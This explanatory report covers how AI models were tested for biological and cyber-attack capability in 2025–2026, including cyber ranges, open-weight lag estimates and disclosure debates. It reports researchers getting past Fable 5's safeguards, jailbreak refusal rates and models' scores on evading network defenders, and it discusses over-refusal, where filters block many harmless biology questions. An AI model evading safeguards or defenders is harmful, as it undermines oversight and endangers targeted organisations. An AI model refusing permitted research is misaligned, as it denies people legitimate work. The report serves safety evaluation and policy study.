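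OpenAI ran a worst-case test of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible at harmful biological tasks and cyber attacks, and let it search the web for the biological ones. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High threshold. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available.

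This is much better evidence than a test of the unaltered model, because OpenAI's staff did what a capable attacker would do, probably with more computing power. But o3 had already outscored specialist virologists on a written test by then, so it was only moderately reassuring that the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3. The result also covers only the methods available in August 2025, while anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can use whatever training methods and tools appear later.

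*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that developers should do their most thorough capability elicitation before an open-weight release, and keep monitoring closed models after release.

### What testers can safely publish

Knowing exactly which obstacle a new model has removed would help a government prepare for a biological attack, but it would also help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues warn that full records of a company's tests could reveal details about particular pathogens or ways around its safeguards. Developers may also accidentally include published test questions in training data, and later models will then score well without being more capable.

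Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Governments with their own testing institutes can see some of the details, while others have to plan around the cautious public summary.

Researchers can sometimes publish a study while restricting access to its sensitive details. When Microsoft and its partners published their 2025 study of redesigned toxins that evaded DNA screening, they gave the sensitive data to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which decides who may see it. This worked because only a few organisations had to act on the details, and the researchers could identify them. A finding that a model helps novices with one stage of making a weapon would be harder to share this way because it would matter to far more people, including every government.

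### Proving danger or proving safety

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel stresses the danger of waiting, because evidence may come too late to use. The panel calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic".

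Governments can't avoid the dilemma, but they can decide whether officials must prove danger or companies must prove safety.

Those who want companies to prove safety can argue that the alternative rewards weak testing. A model scores low if testers don't draw out its full abilities, so if officials must prove danger, a company benefits from testing badly and from giving outsiders only a few days to test. Weak tests would count against a company that had to prove safety. The company also has the model, the staff and the records, so it can produce evidence far more easily than anyone else. And if a release is irreversible, a mistaken decision to allow it can't be undone.

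The opposing argument also starts from elicitation. If every test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, no amount of testing can prove that an ability is absent, and a regulator could always ask for one more test. A rule requiring such proof before release could keep useful models from researchers indefinitely, including those who develop vaccines or repair software.

A false alarm has already disrupted access to AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not check nationalities quickly enough. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable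 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass had given nobody a new ability. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the government did lift the controls.

Researchers also face smaller false alarms every day. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. In June, thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 switched users to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions.

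Blocking harmless questions by mistake is hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose that ten out of a million biology questions come from would-be attackers, and that a filter catches all ten but wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest. It would block about 20,000 harmless questions, or 2,000 for every dangerous one. That may be justified if answering one of the ten could lead to an epidemic, but may not be if all ten attackers could find the answer in a textbook. Nobody seems to have measured how much legitimate research these filters delay.

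A sensible rule would depend on whether the company can reverse the release. If it can monitor a closed model and withdraw it within hours, waiting for signs of danger is less risky, though some harm could occur before the withdrawal. An open-weight release can't be withdrawn, so the case for making the developer show beforehand that even an altered version is safe enough is stronger. In either case, a regulator could ask for specified evidence, such as a minimum testing period and results at several levels of computation, instead of proof that an ability is absent, which is impossible to provide.

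### Reporting standards, retests and margins

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what a company should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover details such as how many questions a test had, how the testers elicited the model's abilities and how well human experts did. If a company withholds a detail for security reasons, it can still meet the criterion by having a third party confirm that detail.

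*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report included an example question or fully described how the model's capabilities were elicited. None stated what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong, which a regulator would most need to know in a dispute over the burden of proof.

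Missing details can change what a score means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level with them on the others. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it used an easier format in which a model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models in its standard format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

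All three reports were published before the standard, so they can't be used to judge whether it has changed what companies publish. The o3 example shows the value of testing again after release, because SecureBio's retest found progress that the first test had missed. A result like that can lead to stronger safeguards on a closed model, but it can only serve as a warning about an open-weight model, which people may already have downloaded.

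After the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5. It blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The American government's testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

A company can also build a margin into its tests by taking precautions at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. The average gain of about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam is a rough guide to how wide the margin might need to be, although some models gained more. This kind of margin is no longer possible on written biology tests, because the leading models already outscore the experts.

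## Cyber attack in 2026: a crossing that was observed

In 2026 AI models became able to break into a simulation of a hardened company network without human help. Testers could follow the attack almost from beginning to end, which they can't do with a biological weapon.

### How testers measure an attack

A cyber range is a simulated company network that testers build for an AI model to attack. Simpler tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, check one skill at a time by asking the model to find a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a range, the model has to combine many skills over a long attack. UK AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" that has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

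Testers can measure cyber capability this way because a simulated attack, like a real one, is software acting on computers. They can see whether the model gains control, so they don't have to grade a written plan. They can also reset the network and run the test again. Testing biological capability as fully would require someone to make a weapon.

Even a range leaves out part of a real attack. In UK AISI's early ranges, the model already had access to the network, no staff were looking for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

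### From a weak network to a hardened one

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave UK AISI early access. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial site. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

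In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI. The improvement on The Last Ones could have been luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18 per cent of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, since no model had completed that range before. A developer can therefore improve a model noticeably without announcing a new one, so a test done at launch may soon be out of date.

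Forecasts were less useful than tests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and had shortened this to 4.7 months by February 2026. Capabilities would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

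UK AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The earlier ranges had a weak path planted for models to find, but Zero Energy did not. The testers told the models only their goal, which was to take control of a fictional company's research systems.

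UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The table also includes figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
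| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs at the median price come to about $2,000, excluding the cost of building the range. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million.

Twelve successes in a row are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra was reliable under these conditions. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing this, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably above 78 per cent. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain because it excludes runs that didn't finish.

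Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he had expected the range to last much longer. Just under five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GPT-6 Astra, about as long as it took to build Zero Energy. Now that the leading models succeed every time, testers can use the range to compare later models only on speed and cost.

### What the result leaves open

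UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results apply to someone who has stolen a model or found a way around its safeguards, not to an ordinary customer.

A setup error also made the network easier to attack than UK AISI had intended. It gave the models extra access at the start, so they could skip an early stage. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limitations. The systems lacked the latest security updates, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to intrusions.

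Other differences could make a real company easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees who might click on a malicious link and no neglected old systems. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, so the result is a poor guide to how well a model would attack them.

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limitation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evasion, however, it scored 52 per cent, against 51 per cent for the older model. A good security team might still catch GPT-6 Astra, especially if an attack lasts more than a day, though GPT-6.2 Astra's faster runs would leave the team less time.

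UK AISI also tested the models only on their own, so it did not measure how much they would help human attackers. Zorz notes that the models might do better with human guidance, better tools or a larger budget. A criminal group with experienced hackers could provide all three.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had reported the danger months before UK AISI published its results. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. The company was already preparing for each new model to reach its High threshold. In August 2026 it disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had crossed that threshold.

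OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this second ability. UK AISI said its results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

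Irregular's September assessment seems to conflict with this, because it found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how well protected a target must be to count as hardened, so two competent testers could disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

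OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. The company tested its safeguards and security controls more heavily and tightened its internal handling of the model, according to IT Brief New Zealand. According to OpenAI's safety overview, it also began requiring models to pass a test for misaligned behaviour before staff could use them.

Axios had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the model's Critical rating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). A limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI planned to offer it over the following days to subscribers on ChatGPT's main paid plans and to software developers. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November with the same rating.

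The restrictions therefore apply mainly to what the model will do, and only partly to who can use it. OpenAI reports that in tests of techniques for getting around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The safeguards have to stop a persistent attacker every time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, five attempts would produce at least one answer 36 per cent of the time from Astra and 93 per cent of the time from Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

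Anthropic had been more restrictive with Mythos Preview. According to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), it withheld the model from general release and started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

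GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. This shows how little time a company can gain for defenders by withholding a model when a competitor has a similar one. Both models could attack a weak network, so the equal result doesn't mean Mythos Preview was harmless.

### How long defenders have

Restrictions on closed models help defenders only until an open-weight model can do the same things. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

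In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. It based this on GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's combined cyber score. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

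*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured general ability instead and found a lag of only 93 days on 3 December. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared.

Adding these lags to GPT-6 Astra's release date gives a rough idea of when an open-weight model might match it:

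| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag | Date of an open-weight equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months | March to early April 2027 |
| UK AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months | January to early April 2027 |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 5.7 months | Late February 2027 |
| Raschka | General | 93 days | 5 December 2026 |

The cyber estimates are the better guide here. They may differ from Raschka's partly because Moonshot AI deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attack code before releasing the model's weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). General ability can therefore spread faster than hacking ability if developers limit hacking ability. Other developers may not do so, and users may be able to restore the missing skill with further training.

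Independent confirmation came on 1 December, when UK AISI published its results, 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. By then, nearly half of the warning period had passed, and defenders had three to four months left on Epoch AI's estimate. UK AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests until about the start of October, which may explain part of the delay.

These dates depend on the lag staying the same and on nobody stealing a closed model. Today's open-weight models are not necessarily safe in the meantime. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

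The NCSC advises putting fewer systems on the internet and installing security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Software makers are already fixing flaws at a record rate. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But a fix protects only those who install it. An NCSC official warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

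As of early November, experts had not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in discovered flaws. The safeguards and fixes may be working, attackers may need time to adopt new tools, or success in a cyber range may exaggerate what models can do against real companies. An open-weight model that can beat Zero Energy would help separate these explanations, because safeguards could no longer account for a lack of attacks.

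### Who raised the alarm

OpenAI noticed the crossing first because it could test GPT-6.2 Astra during development, and the public learned of it because the company chose to disclose the model's rating. UK AISI then provided outside evidence, having tested Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. It could do this because it had a hard enough range, results from earlier models for comparison, and access to the models with their safeguards off.

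The warning also reached the NCSC, an organisation that could use it. The NCSC had helped to review Zero Energy, so it already understood the test, and it published a response on the day the results came out. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. Biology has no comparable arrangement between a tester that can observe the ability directly and an agency that tells potential victims how to prepare.

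International bodies did much less. The most direct warning came in June from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It expected AI to transform cyber attack and defence, and said that "the timeline is not years, it is months." In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, also expressed concern.

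The Five Eyes warning was timely, but it came from five allied governments. The UN's scientific panel had no power to test the Astra models, and the network of national institutes works on testing methods and does not judge individual models. The signatories of the Paris Call had promised in November to seek rapid alerts about signs of serious harm, but they had no system for sending them. Other governments therefore had to rely on OpenAI's statements and a British institute's report.

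That report covers only one company. UK AISI has published Zero Energy results for three OpenAI models and expects to test other developers' models later. Anthropic's models were the first to complete both of the institute's earlier ranges, but the company twice declined to submit a new model in September.
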